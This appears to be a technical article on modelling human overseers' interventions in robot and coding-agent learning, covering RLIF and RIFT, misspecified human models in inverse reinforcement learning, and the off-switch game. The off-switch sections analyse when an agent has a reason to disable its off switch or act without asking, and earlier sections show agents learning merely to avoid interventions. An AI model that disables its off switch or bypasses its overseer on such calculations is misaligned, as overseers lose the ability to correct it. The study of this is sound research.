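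The participants also never saw V*, which came from a program that had learned its own way of doing each task. A person might prefer a different way, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. By the program's values, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. In the rest, the measured shortfall was zero or negative, so a deterministic rule with a positive threshold would predict no takeover. People may not follow such a rule, or the program's values may have been a poor estimate of theirs.

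Two details of the procedure may favour the progress model. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If those were the instructions, the participants were partly following the rule that the study then found in their behaviour. The paper also uses the term "held-out" for both the data used to choose k and δ and the data in the results. If these were the same data, the scores are somewhat too high.

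### A sharp rule that produces a smooth curve

A consistent overseer can also look noisy if their decisions depend on what happened earlier. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied 60 parents whose four- and five-year-old children were putting on hockey clothes. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite this study to support their view of robot supervision, since a parent, like a robot's supervisor, has to decide whether a struggling learner needs help.

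In the model, the child has some fixed chance p of finishing a step of the task in any second. The parent doesn't know p and starts with an estimate, which falls after each second of failure. A parent who begins as if they had seen one success and nine failures has an estimate of 1/10. After ten more failures, it is 1/20. Each second, the parent compares the value of taking over with the value of waiting:

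−(cost of a second) + μ × (value of the child succeeding) + (1 − μ) × (value of the situation after another failure),

where μ is the current estimate. The parent takes over as soon as waiting is worth less. This rule has no noise, so a given parent always waits the same number of seconds, T, and takes over if the child hasn't finished by then. The chance of a takeover is (1 − p)ᵀ.

If T is 20, the parent takes over 36 per cent of the time when p is 5 per cent, 67 per cent when it is 2 per cent, and 82 per cent when it is 1 per cent. The takeover rate rises smoothly with difficulty even though the parent's rule is sharp, because chance determines whether the child finishes first. An overseer who gives every stuck cart exactly 20 seconds to free itself would produce the same kind of curve. Waiting times would distinguish this overseer from a noisy one, since this overseer's takeovers would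 all come 20 seconds after the cart got stuck, while a noisy overseer's would be spread out.

Parents took over more when the task was harder and when they thought their child was less capable. They took over less after reading a note that described getting dressed as a chance to learn. The model reproduced all three effects, while versions without skill or difficulty, and one with a fixed probability of intervening, did not. However, the parents rated their children's ability after the task, so having to help could have lowered their ratings. Shachnai and colleagues also didn't fit a version with noisy decisions. Their study shows that a sharp rule applied to changing beliefs can account for gradual differences in takeover rates, but it doesn't rule out noise in parents' decisions.

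### Testing a simulated overseer

Researchers often want a model of the overseer so that they can compare learning algorithms without recruiting people. For that purpose, the model has to lead to the same conclusions about the algorithms as real overseers would, even if it mispredicts many individual takeovers.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with four participants, who supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with three simulated overseers. One intervened based on progress, one based on action suboptimality and one at random. Their corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The ranking under the progress-based overseer was identical to the ranking under the human participants, a rank correlation of 1.

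Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. But some of the order may mean little, because two of the algorithms, RLIF and a method called HIL, failed to learn with real people in the time available, and their order could easily change in another experiment. Swapping two adjacent algorithms would lower the correlation only to 0.94. The result is a good reason to prefer the progress model for this kind of benchmark, but quite different overseers could produce the same ranking.

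A similar problem arises with people who use coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions and tested them in two ways. One test compared each simulated user's replies with what the real user had said at the same point. The other gave each simulated user two new agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A faithful simulation should lead to better results with the second agent.

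On the first test, the new method scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 51.3 for an earlier method that works from a script of the user's messages. On the second test, with the new method's users, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the scripted users it won 55.6 per cent, not significantly better than chance. The scripted users mostly accepted whatever the agent did when it left the recorded path.

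Language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the same thing could happen with a model of a robot's overseer. Training changes the policy, and a model that predicts takeovers well on the old log may fail on actions the old policy never took. After each round of training, it's worth scoring the model on new interventions before adding them to the data.

### Interruptions of coding agents

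Coding agents also provide evidence from ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to publish their logs. A user can interrupt an agent while it is working, much like pressing an emergency stop, or wait until it finishes to object.

Users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected afterwards in another 45.7 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted only about one in eleven of the turns they disapproved of. A learner that treated every uninterrupted turn as approved would be wrong about nearly half of them.

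These users do not necessarily have a miss rate of 91 per cent. Some faults become visible only when the agent has finished, and users may not be watching while it works. Code is also easy to undo, so waiting often does little harm. An overseer has a stronger reason to act at once when a robot is about to drop a glass jar. The later objections are still useful for checking a model, because they help to show whether users who did not intervene earlier approved, were not paying attention, or were waiting.

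These figures have limits too. The developers chose to share their sessions and may not be typical, and Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify the objections. An interruption can also affect a session's success rating. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common problems was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. A low rating for such a session doesn't show that the agent's actions justified stopping it.

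People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. In about 20 per cent of sessions, new users let the agent work without approving each action. More experienced users gave it more freedom but didn't intervene much more often. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, but once they let the agent run, they have to notice the bad action and interrupt. A model fitted to a person's first sessions should therefore be tested again on later ones.

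## How the choice of model changes what is learned

A learner that assumes a sharp threshold for intervention learns a constraint on which actions are allowed. If it assumes a smooth curve instead, it learns graded values, because it treats actions that provoke more interventions as worse. The two assumptions can lead to opposite rankings of the same options, as they do when the warehouse cart chooses between two routes to a shelf.

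### Two routes to the same shelf

Route X consists of ten manoeuvres of kind C, each with a shortfall of 2, so its total shortfall is 20. Route Y has nine manoeuvres of kind A, which have no shortfall, and one of kind D, with a shortfall of 4. Y is therefore better by 16.

A learner that fits a sharp rule to the warehouse log puts the threshold between 2 and 4. That allows C and forbids D, so the cart takes X even though the loss is five times as large. More data wouldn't help, because the threshold is already correct.

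A learner that uses the recovered log-odds as scores gets totals of −9.9 for X and −25.5 for Y, where lower is better. It prefers Y by about 15.6, close to the true difference of 16. With real counts from a log of this size, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.7. Most of that error comes from the nine manoeuvres of kind A, because the overseer rarely interrupts them.

We can justify adding shortfalls along a route if we ignore discounting and chance. Let V(s) be the total reward if the overseer drives from state s to the end. An action that earns r and leads to state s′ has a shortfall of V(s) − r − V(s′). When we add these up along a route, every V in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves V(start) − V(end) − total reward. Two routes with the same start and end therefore differ in total shortfall by exactly as much as they differ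 in reward.

Summing the shortfalls works only if each action's value is calculated as if the overseer drives afterward. If it is calculated as if the cart keeps driving, the first action's value can already include the loss from later mistakes, and the sum counts those mistakes twice. With discounting, later shortfalls also need smaller weights.

The unknown threshold cancels out of this comparison only because both routes have ten manoeuvres. Each score estimates (g − c)/s, so the threshold contributes −10c/s to both totals. A route with twenty manoeuvres of kind C has a total shortfall of 40, but its scores add up to −19.9, so it looks better than X. To compare routes of different lengths, the learner has to add c/s back to every score, which again requires an action known to have no shortfall.

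Graded values can also support a constraint. If the warehouse allows a total shortfall of at most 10 per trip, the cart may take Y but not X, the opposite of what the rule for single manoeuvres permits.

### An agent that simply avoids interventions

RLIF and similar methods penalise each intervention instead of inferring values from the overseer's decisions. What the agent learns then depends on how the overseer actually behaves, even if no one has modelled that behaviour.

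An overseer with a sharp threshold of 3 never interrupts X and always interrupts Y once, so the agent chooses X. The noisy overseer interrupts X 2.7 times on average and Y 9 × 0.05 + 0.73 = 1.18 times, so the same agent chooses Y. These averages assume that the cart continues after each interruption. If the first interruption ends the trip, the cart completes X 4 per cent of the time and Y 17 per cent of the time, so Y is still the better choice.

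| Basis for choosing | Route X | Route Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total shortfall | 20 | 4 | Y |
| Constraint from the sharp rule | allowed | forbidden | X |
| Sum of log-odds | −9.9 | −25.5 | Y |
| Interventions by a sharp overseer | 0 | 1 | X |
| Interventions by the noisy overseer | 2.7 | 1.18 | Y |

Noise doesn't always lead an agent like this to choose the better route, because the probability of an intervention can't exceed 1. If we replace the D in route Y with a disaster that has a shortfall of 100, Y provokes about 1.45 interventions. That is still fewer than X, so the agent chooses Y. It makes this mistake because every intervention carries the same penalty, even though one may matter more than ten others.

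### Why avoiding interventions leaves a choice open

Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically. For any policy, we can list the share of time it spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. That list is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all policies, including those that choose actions at random, fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides.

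The intervention rate is the sum of each share multiplied by the chance φ that the overseer intervenes there. Because the rate is linear in the shares, it is lowest on a face of the solid, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole flat side. Avoiding interventions brings the agent to that face but doesn't determine where on it the agent ends up.

Suppose the cart can also take route W, which has ten manoeuvres of kind A and no shortfall. The possible policies are now the mixtures of three routes, which form a triangle. Under the sharp overseer, neither W nor X provokes any interventions, so the lowest face is the edge between them, and an agent anywhere on that edge has no interventions left to avoid. Under the noisy overseer, W provokes 0.5 interventions, Y 1.18 and X 2.7, so the lowest face is the corner W.

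Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between two points on this face. Here it is 20 for the sharp overseer and zero for the noisy one. If the difference is small, any policy that minimises interventions is good enough, but if it is large, no fixed way of picking a point can be right for every task. They prove that for any point a method picks, some reward makes another point on the face better.

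An action can also fall outside the face even though the overseer would allow it. For example, the overseer may not react when a cart enters a narrow aisle, but if the cart can only get out by scraping a rack, an intervention has become unavoidable.

### What different kinds of error do to the face

Suppose a sharp overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e at every step, whatever the size of the shortfall. Where φ was 0 it becomes e, and where it was 1 it becomes 1 − e. Both cases fit the formula e + (1 − 2e)φ. Each policy's shares add up to 1, so a policy whose intervention rate was I now has the rate

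e + (1 − 2e)I.

If e is below one half, this rate rises with I, so the policies with the lowest rate are the same as before. If false alarms occur at rate f and misses at rate m, the new rate is f + (1 − f − m)I, and the same argument holds as long as f + m is less than 1. Unequal rates can shift the threshold that a learner finds by counting contradictions, but they don't change which policies minimise interventions.

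They also do not help the agent choose between W and X. With an error rate of e, each route leads to 10e interventions on average, so the agent still has no reason to prefer the one without a shortfall.

The argument requires the cart to spend the same amount of time driving under every policy. Otherwise, false alarms push the agent towards shorter routes, even ones that include a bad manoeuvre. With e at 5 per cent, a route of thirty acceptable manoeuvres provokes 1.5 interventions on average, while a route of nine acceptable manoeuvres and one bad one provokes 1.4.

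When the noise depends on value, by contrast, the face of policies with the lowest intervention rate shrinks to the optimal policies. Suppose we measure the shortfall g against the best possible action, so that g is never negative, and the chance of an intervention is F((g − c)/s), with F strictly increasing. The lowest chance at any step is F(−c/s), and only an action with no shortfall achieves it. A policy that never deviates from the best actions therefore has the lowest possible intervention rate, and any policy that regularly deviates has a higher one. In principle, the agent can learn which policies are optimal from these interventions, whereas it can learn only where the threshold is from a perfectly consistent overseer.

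With c = 3 and s = 0.25, the overseer interrupts manoeuvre B about once in 3,000 runs and manoeuvre A almost never, so the agent may never detect the difference in a log of ordinary size. The argument also assumes that the overseer has one threshold for the whole warehouse. If the threshold is 1 near the loading dock and 3 elsewhere, with s = 1, the overseer interrupts perfect driving near the dock 27 per cent of the time, but interrupts a manoeuvre with a shortfall of 1 elsewhere only 12 per cent of the time. An agent that avoids interventions will therefore stay away from the dock.

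### RIFT: using the initial policy to choose

RIFT, short for Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, uses its penalty for departing from the initial policy to choose a point on the face. It maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω × (distance between the new policy and the initial one in state s).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and ω sets its weight. As ω approaches zero, the agent moves onto the lowest face and stays as close to its initial policy as it can there. Pronovost and colleagues show that this is equivalent to treating the logarithm of the initial policy's probabilities as a reward. By the same analysis, an RLIF agent gets zero reward once it has eliminated interventions, so it behaves as randomly as the overseer allows.

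In the three-route example, suppose the initial policy takes W 30 per cent of the time, X 20 per cent and Y 50 per cent. With the sharp overseer, both methods eliminate Y. RLIF then splits its trips evenly between W and X, while RIFT keeps their original ratio and takes W 60 per cent of the time. With the noisy overseer, both methods end up taking W every time.

RIFT is guaranteed never to raise the initial policy's intervention rate, and to lower it unless that policy already had the lowest rate. RLIF can raise the rate if it gives too much weight to randomness. But a policy with a lower intervention rate can still be worse. In the example with the sharp overseer, RIFT raises the average shortfall from the initial policy's 6 to 8, and RLIF raises it to 10, because the overseer made them both give up Y, which was nearly the best route. A learner can't detect this from the interventions, because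 they have become less frequent.

### How well RIFT works

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF in three simulated tasks: controlling a lunar lander, a running two-legged "half cheetah" and a walking bipedal robot. The main simulated overseer followed a sharp rule, and they varied its threshold to make it more or less informative. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF. Its advantage was largest when the overseer was lenient and the initial policy was good, as the geometry predicts.

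Other experiments used overseers that watched only a few physical quantities. When the overseer stopped fast descents near the ground, RLIF learned to stay in the air, while RIFT learned to land. A stricter version of this rule would have stopped even the expert's own landings. Under it, RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert or its own initial policy ever had, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. RIFT did less well with rules about horizontal movement, sometimes crashing into the ground, which those rules did nothing to prevent.

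RIFT also worked when interventions came late. In this test, the overseer intervened a fixed number of steps after the lander crossed the threshold, or on the last step if the episode ended first.

| Delay (steps) | RLIF, successful landings | RIFT, successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

A likely reason is that the initial policy already contains much of what is needed to control the lander, so there is less to learn from badly timed penalties. This test doesn't cover delays that vary, as a person's would.

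The method's dependence on the initial policy is also its main weakness. Pronovost and colleagues showed this by training an initial policy on only the intervention signal. That policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it, because the policy contained no information that the interventions didn't. The weight ω is less of a concern, since performance stayed close to its best when ω varied by a factor of ten to a hundred.

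The random errors in these experiments were all flat, so the experiments don't test whether hesitation narrows the face enough to matter. Running the same lander simulation with an overseer whose probability of intervening follows a logistic curve would test this. RLIF should benefit more than RIFT from any narrowing, because RLIF has no other way of choosing among policies.

### Reading graded values into a sharp overseer's log

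Suppose the overseer follows a sharp rule and always stops D and E and never stops A, B or C. The log-odds of 0 in 100 are not finite, so a learner that assumes a logistic model with s = 1 might use a common fix and add half a case to each count. A, B and C then score −5.3 each, and D and E score 5.3 each. Route X adds up to −53 and route Y to −42, so the learner rates X better by about 11, although Y is actually better by 16.

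The scores contain only the sharp rule's yes-or-no classifications, although they look like graded values. Their size depends on the length of the log. With 1,000 runs of each manoeuvre instead of 100, the scores grow to ±7.6 and the learner's preference for X, the wrong route, grows to 15.

The learner can avoid this if it knows some of the shortfalls and estimates s instead of fixing it. The estimate will then fall towards zero, which indicates that the log contains no gradations. A learner may also get a sensible order for A, B and C by assuming that the score rises steadily with something it can measure, such as the length of a scrape. The order then comes from that assumption, and the overseer's decisions determine only where the threshold lies.

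Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this point. They construct problems with one state and two actions where a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal it completely. If the same action is always better, a rational person always picks it, however much better it is, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person picks it more often the better it is. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each choice, which can't be determined from a finite log.

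Other departures from rationality can also be informative. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues gave a driver one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was, so the learner gained almost no information about the reward from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by going off the road, depending on how much the reward favoured speed, so the learner gained about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

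### Turning hesitation into a hard constraint

The opposite mistake is to build a list of forbidden actions when the overseer is noisy. How bad the result is depends on how often an action must be stopped before the learner forbids it. A learner that forbids anything stopped more than half the time rules out Y. A more cautious learner might forbid anything stopped more than 20 per cent of the time, which adds C to the list and leaves the cart with neither X nor Y. A learner that treats every intervention as proof of a violation will almost certainly forbid all five manoeuvres by the end of the log, since the overseer has a more than 99 per cent chance of stopping A at least once in 100 runs.

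With little data, the learner's verdicts depend partly on chance. If the cart performs each manoeuvre three times and the learner follows the majority outcome, the learner has an 18 per cent chance of forbidding C and the same chance of allowing D.

If the learner wrongly allows D, the cart will perform it again and the overseer will stop it again, so new data can correct the mistake. But if the learner wrongly forbids C, the cart never tries it again, and the log contains nothing further about it. A graded penalty is easier to revise, because the cart will still perform a penalised manoeuvre when the alternative is worse.

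### How wrong models distort the inferred reward

A real overseer probably follows neither model exactly, so it matters how much error each can tolerate. Most theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from watching someone act. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when a learner has unlimited data but the wrong model of the person. They consider whether the inferred reward leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward and, as a stricter standard, whether it puts all policies in the same order.

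If the learner assumes the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the person really is a Boltzmann chooser and the learner's one error is the noise scale. If the learner instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any error in that assumption removes even the guarantee of the right optimal policies.

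The choice between X and Y shows why the harder standard matters. Neither route is optimal, so a guarantee about optimal policies doesn't help a cart that can't take W. Suppose the overseer follows the logistic curve but is on the phone 10 per cent of the time. The overseer then intervenes in a disaster with a shortfall of 40 only 90 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.2. The log-odds for a route with nine manoeuvres of kind A and this disaster add up to −25.8, compared with −11.4 for X. The plain logistic learner still ranks the single manoeuvres correctly, but it scores the disastrous route about 14 better than X, when that route is actually 20 worse.

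If the learner is wrong only about s, every score changes by the same factor, so X and Y keep their order. The harm from overestimating someone's rationality arises under different conditions, when data are limited and rewards have a fixed size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that a wrong noise scale preserves the order of policies. It also suggests that many reasonable algorithms would handle a person who never takes some actions by giving those actions a small probability.

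A wrong discount factor is harder to tolerate. For example, a reward might add 99 when the cart enters aisle 4 and subtract 100 when it leaves on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 99 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. Including them changes no shortfall, and the learner can't tell from the log whether they belong in the reward. If the cart then plans with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth only 90, and each visit to aisle 4 gives a net reward of 9, so the cart will make detours to go there.

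Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the state. They expected a small error in the discount factor to do only a little damage, but left the analysis to later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the damage can in principle be large however small the error is. This is true of both deterministic and probabilistic models. Limiting the kinds of reward the learner considers can help, for example by excluding rewards for merely entering an aisle.

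Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any data set, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but for whom the inferred reward has this large error. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, so it is unlikely to occur by accident.

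The positive result requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, k, as the reward changes. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/k times the error in the model. For a logistic overseer with c = 3 and s = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of an intervention. If the learner knows that a shortfall lies between 0 and 6, k is 0.045 and the multiplier is 44. If the shortfall could be as large as 10, k falls to 0.0009 and the multiplier rises to about 2,200. The guarantee is therefore informative for actions near the threshold but almost useless for disasters. It doesn't cover an overseer with a miss rate, because the logarithm of the chance of no intervention then flattens out for large shortfalls. It also doesn't cover a sharp rule, because the probability jumps at the threshold.

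Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with data from lunar lander attempts by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal behaviour towards the way these people flew, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a model of an overseer, although the people were flying the lander rather than deciding when to stop it.

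Systematic mistakes by the overseer are a bigger danger than a slightly wrong curve. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic or biased in other ways, and a learner that assumed these people were Boltzmann-rational. The learner's inferences could be worse than its initial beliefs. In many cases it did much better when it modelled the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. A short-sighted overseer, for example, might ignore a cart that has turned towards a blocked aisle until it reaches the blockage, and a Boltzmann learner would infer that the turn was fine.

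People are also consistent in their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the learner knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and then stick to it. In a cooperative cooking game, their model predicted human players' actions about as well as a model trained on far more human data.

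The same assumption would change what a learner infers from an overseer who stops manoeuvre B in all ten runs. If the overseer's errors are new in each run, the stops favour a shortfall of 5 over the true shortfall of 1 by nearly 500 million to 1. If the overseer decided once and then repeated the decision, the stops favour a shortfall of 5 by only 7 to 1.

### Learning constraints with a smooth model

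A smooth model can also be used to learn about danger when the agent already knows its task. In Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent sees its reward but not the safety constraints, and the overseer stops it with probability

1 − exp(−αD).

D is the total danger the overseer expects from the agent's policy, with later danger counting for less, and α is the overseer's caution. Baur and colleagues use a similar curve, but their overseer adds up past mistakes instead of predicting future danger. The agent subtracts its estimate of each action's danger from its reward, so it learns a graded penalty, even though Poletti and colleagues call it a constraint.

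We can apply the formula to the warehouse if we assume that the danger of each manoeuvre ends with the manoeuvre. With α = 1, the danger is minus the logarithm of the share of runs without an intervention. That gives 0.05 for A, 0.31 for C and 1.31 for D, so the total danger is 3.15 for route X and 1.77 for route Y. These totals correspond to a 4 per cent chance of completing X without a stop and a 17 per cent chance for Y. The learner correctly chooses Y, but it estimates that X is less than twice as bad as Y, when X is five times as bad.

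Unlike log-odds, these scores have a natural zero, because an action without danger never leads to a stop. The learner can therefore compare routes of different lengths without knowing c. But it treats every false alarm and hesitation as a sign of danger, so it rates manoeuvre A as slightly dangerous even though it is safe.

Poletti and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated overseer, it earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. The overseer followed the formula the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show what happens when the formula is wrong.

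In one experiment, 100 volunteers watched nine videos of an agent and said whether and when they would stop it. For three of the four videos whose results are plotted, the typical human stopping time was close to the model's for at least one discount factor. This is weak support for the model, because the comparison tried several discount factors for each video and did not require a single one to fit all the videos.

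Later work assesses danger over whole stretches of behaviour. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) study how to learn an unknown definition of safety from sparse feedback by identifying which parts of a trajectory were responsible for that feedback. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) collects judgements of trajectories only when the agent does something new. In many of its simulated tasks, the agent did nearly as well as if it had known the true safety costs. An overseer who judges whole routes can accept Y and reject X, which no shortfall threshold for single manoeuvres can do.

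## How much an agent should infer from one intervention

Sometimes an agent has to react to a single intervention, without a log of earlier ones to average over. Suppose a cart assigns a 90 per cent probability that the manoeuvre it has begun is of kind A, which has no shortfall, and a 10 per cent probability that it is of kind E, which has a shortfall of 5. The overseer then presses the emergency stop.

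By Bayes' rule, the odds of E after the stop are the odds before it, 1 to 9, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance that the overseer stops an E divided by the chance that they stop an A. The three models below come from the warehouse log, and the last is the sharp rule with its fitted flat error rate of 16.6 per cent.

| Model | Chance of stopping A | Chance of stopping E | Ratio | Belief in E after one stop | After two stops |
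|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | 0 | 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic | 0.05 | 0.88 | 17.6 | 66% | 97% |
| Flat error | 0.166 | 0.834 | 5.0 | 36% | 74% |

The last column assumes that the cart tries the same manoeuvre again and that the overseer's errors are independent.

The certainty in the first row is a problem if the overseer pressed the button by accident. If the overseer allows the same manoeuvre the next day, the deterministic rule gives that decision a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't produce a new belief.

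With the logistic rates, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, because the overseer can't stop an action more than 100 per cent of the time. Even if we replace E with a disaster that has a shortfall of 100, one stop raises the cart's belief in the disaster only to 69 per cent. The strength of the evidence from one intervention therefore depends mainly on how often the overseer stops acceptable actions.

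### Inferring less and complying less

Suppose a stop loses the warehouse 2 units of value through delay, whichever manoeuvre it interrupts. Compared with stopping, carrying on is worth 2 if the manoeuvre is an A and −3 if it is an E. After the overseer presses the button, the cart's expected value for carrying on is −3 under the sharp rule, −1.3 under the logistic model and +0.2 under flat error. If the cart chooses the option with the higher expected value, it will stay put under the first two models and drive off again under the third.

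The cart could instead stay put whenever the overseer stops it, and use the 36 per cent only to decide how much to change its policy. How much an agent learns from an intervention and whether it complies are separate design choices, although a single calculation of expected value will settle both unless the designer keeps them apart.

When it does settle both, compliance can depend on small errors in the estimate. In this example, the cart complies only if it believes the flat error rate is below one in seven, or 14.3 per cent. The estimate from the warehouse log is 16.6 per cent with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so 500 decisions are too few to say with any confidence whether the overseer's true error rate is below that threshold. If the cart were 99 per cent sure of A, it would comply only if the overseer's error rate were below 1.5 per cent.

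### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working. The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

- act at once, bypassing the overseer, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, so that the overseer can allow it or switch the agent off
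- switch itself off, which yields 0

The overseer knows U and the agent doesn't. Let p(U) be the chance that the overseer allows an action worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[p(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational overseer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive if the agent thinks U could have either sign, even if it is almost sure the action is good. The cart expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from acting at once and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from waiting, so Δ is 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

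The argument requires the overseer's decision to depend on U. If lightning were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the agent would gain nothing by waiting to see whether it strikes.

When the agent's first choice is to act, Δ also equals the chance of a stop multiplied by the expected loss it prevents. The agent therefore has a reason to wait exactly when a stop would convince it that carrying on was a mistake. With the rates from the warehouse log, Δ is 0.17 under the logistic model and −0.05 under flat error. A cart therefore leaves its switch alone if it fits the logistic model to the log, but has a reason to disable it if it fits the flat-error model.

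### A noisier overseer and a more certain agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the overseer make mistakes according to the logistic model, with the threshold at the point where acting and stopping are equally good. (They write β for s, which is the inverse of the usual β.) For the cart, Δ becomes:

| Cart's belief in E | Rational overseer | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
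| 30% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| 1% | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.51 |

The incentive falls as the overseer gets noisier and as the cart becomes more certain of A. If the cart were certain, any noise would make Δ negative, because the overseer could only make things worse.

For an agent whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

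Δ = σ²·E[p′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here p′ is the slope of the overseer's curve, which measures how strongly the decision responds to value, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because those corrections depend on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would lose if the corrections were independent of U. For a probit overseer with a noise scale of 1 and an action with a mean value of 1, Δ is 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32 when σ is 2, so the agent waits. When σ is 0.5, Δ is 0.06 − 0.19 = −0.13, so the agent acts without asking.

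In a simulation where the agent received a noisy hint about U, the human and agent together did best when the agent's uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Other kinds of error

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that normally distributed beliefs and logistic errors are often unrealistic. They reduce the game to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the overseer's chance of deciding correctly in each case. For the cart with the logged rates, these are 0.9, 2, −3, 0.95 and 0.88, which give the same Δ of 0.17 as before.

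The five-number formula doesn't quite cover every pattern of error, though it is presented as if it did, because it assumes that the overseer is as likely to stop a very good action as a slightly good one. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 9, equally often, and the overseer wrongly stops 40 per cent of the small ones and none of the large ones. The overseer is right about 80 per cent of good actions, so the formula values a good action at 0.8 × 5 = 4 if the agent waits. The correct value is (0.6 × 1 + 9)/2 = 4.8. Waiting is worthwhile more often with an overseer who errs mainly near the threshold than with one who makes as many errors regardless of an action's value.

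Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the agent learn the overseer's values from a set of stated preferences. With their main model, a probit overseer, they find, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did, that an agent with no uncertainty never waits for a noisy overseer. They also try an overseer with no randomness, who can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than some limit. An agent with no uncertainty has no reason to wait for this overseer when the options are that close, although it may when they are further apart. So a deterministic model of the overseer doesn't guarantee deference, which depends on whether the overseer can go wrong in a case where the agent believes that it can't go wrong itself.

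Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, to compare four ways for the agent to estimate values. An agent that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never waited for the overseer. The three agents that kept some measure of uncertainty sometimes waited, and the differences between them were fairly small.

### When an agent should obey orders

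The off-switch game takes the agent's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an agent that learns from a series of orders given by a person whose choices follow a Boltzmann model. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's reward and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

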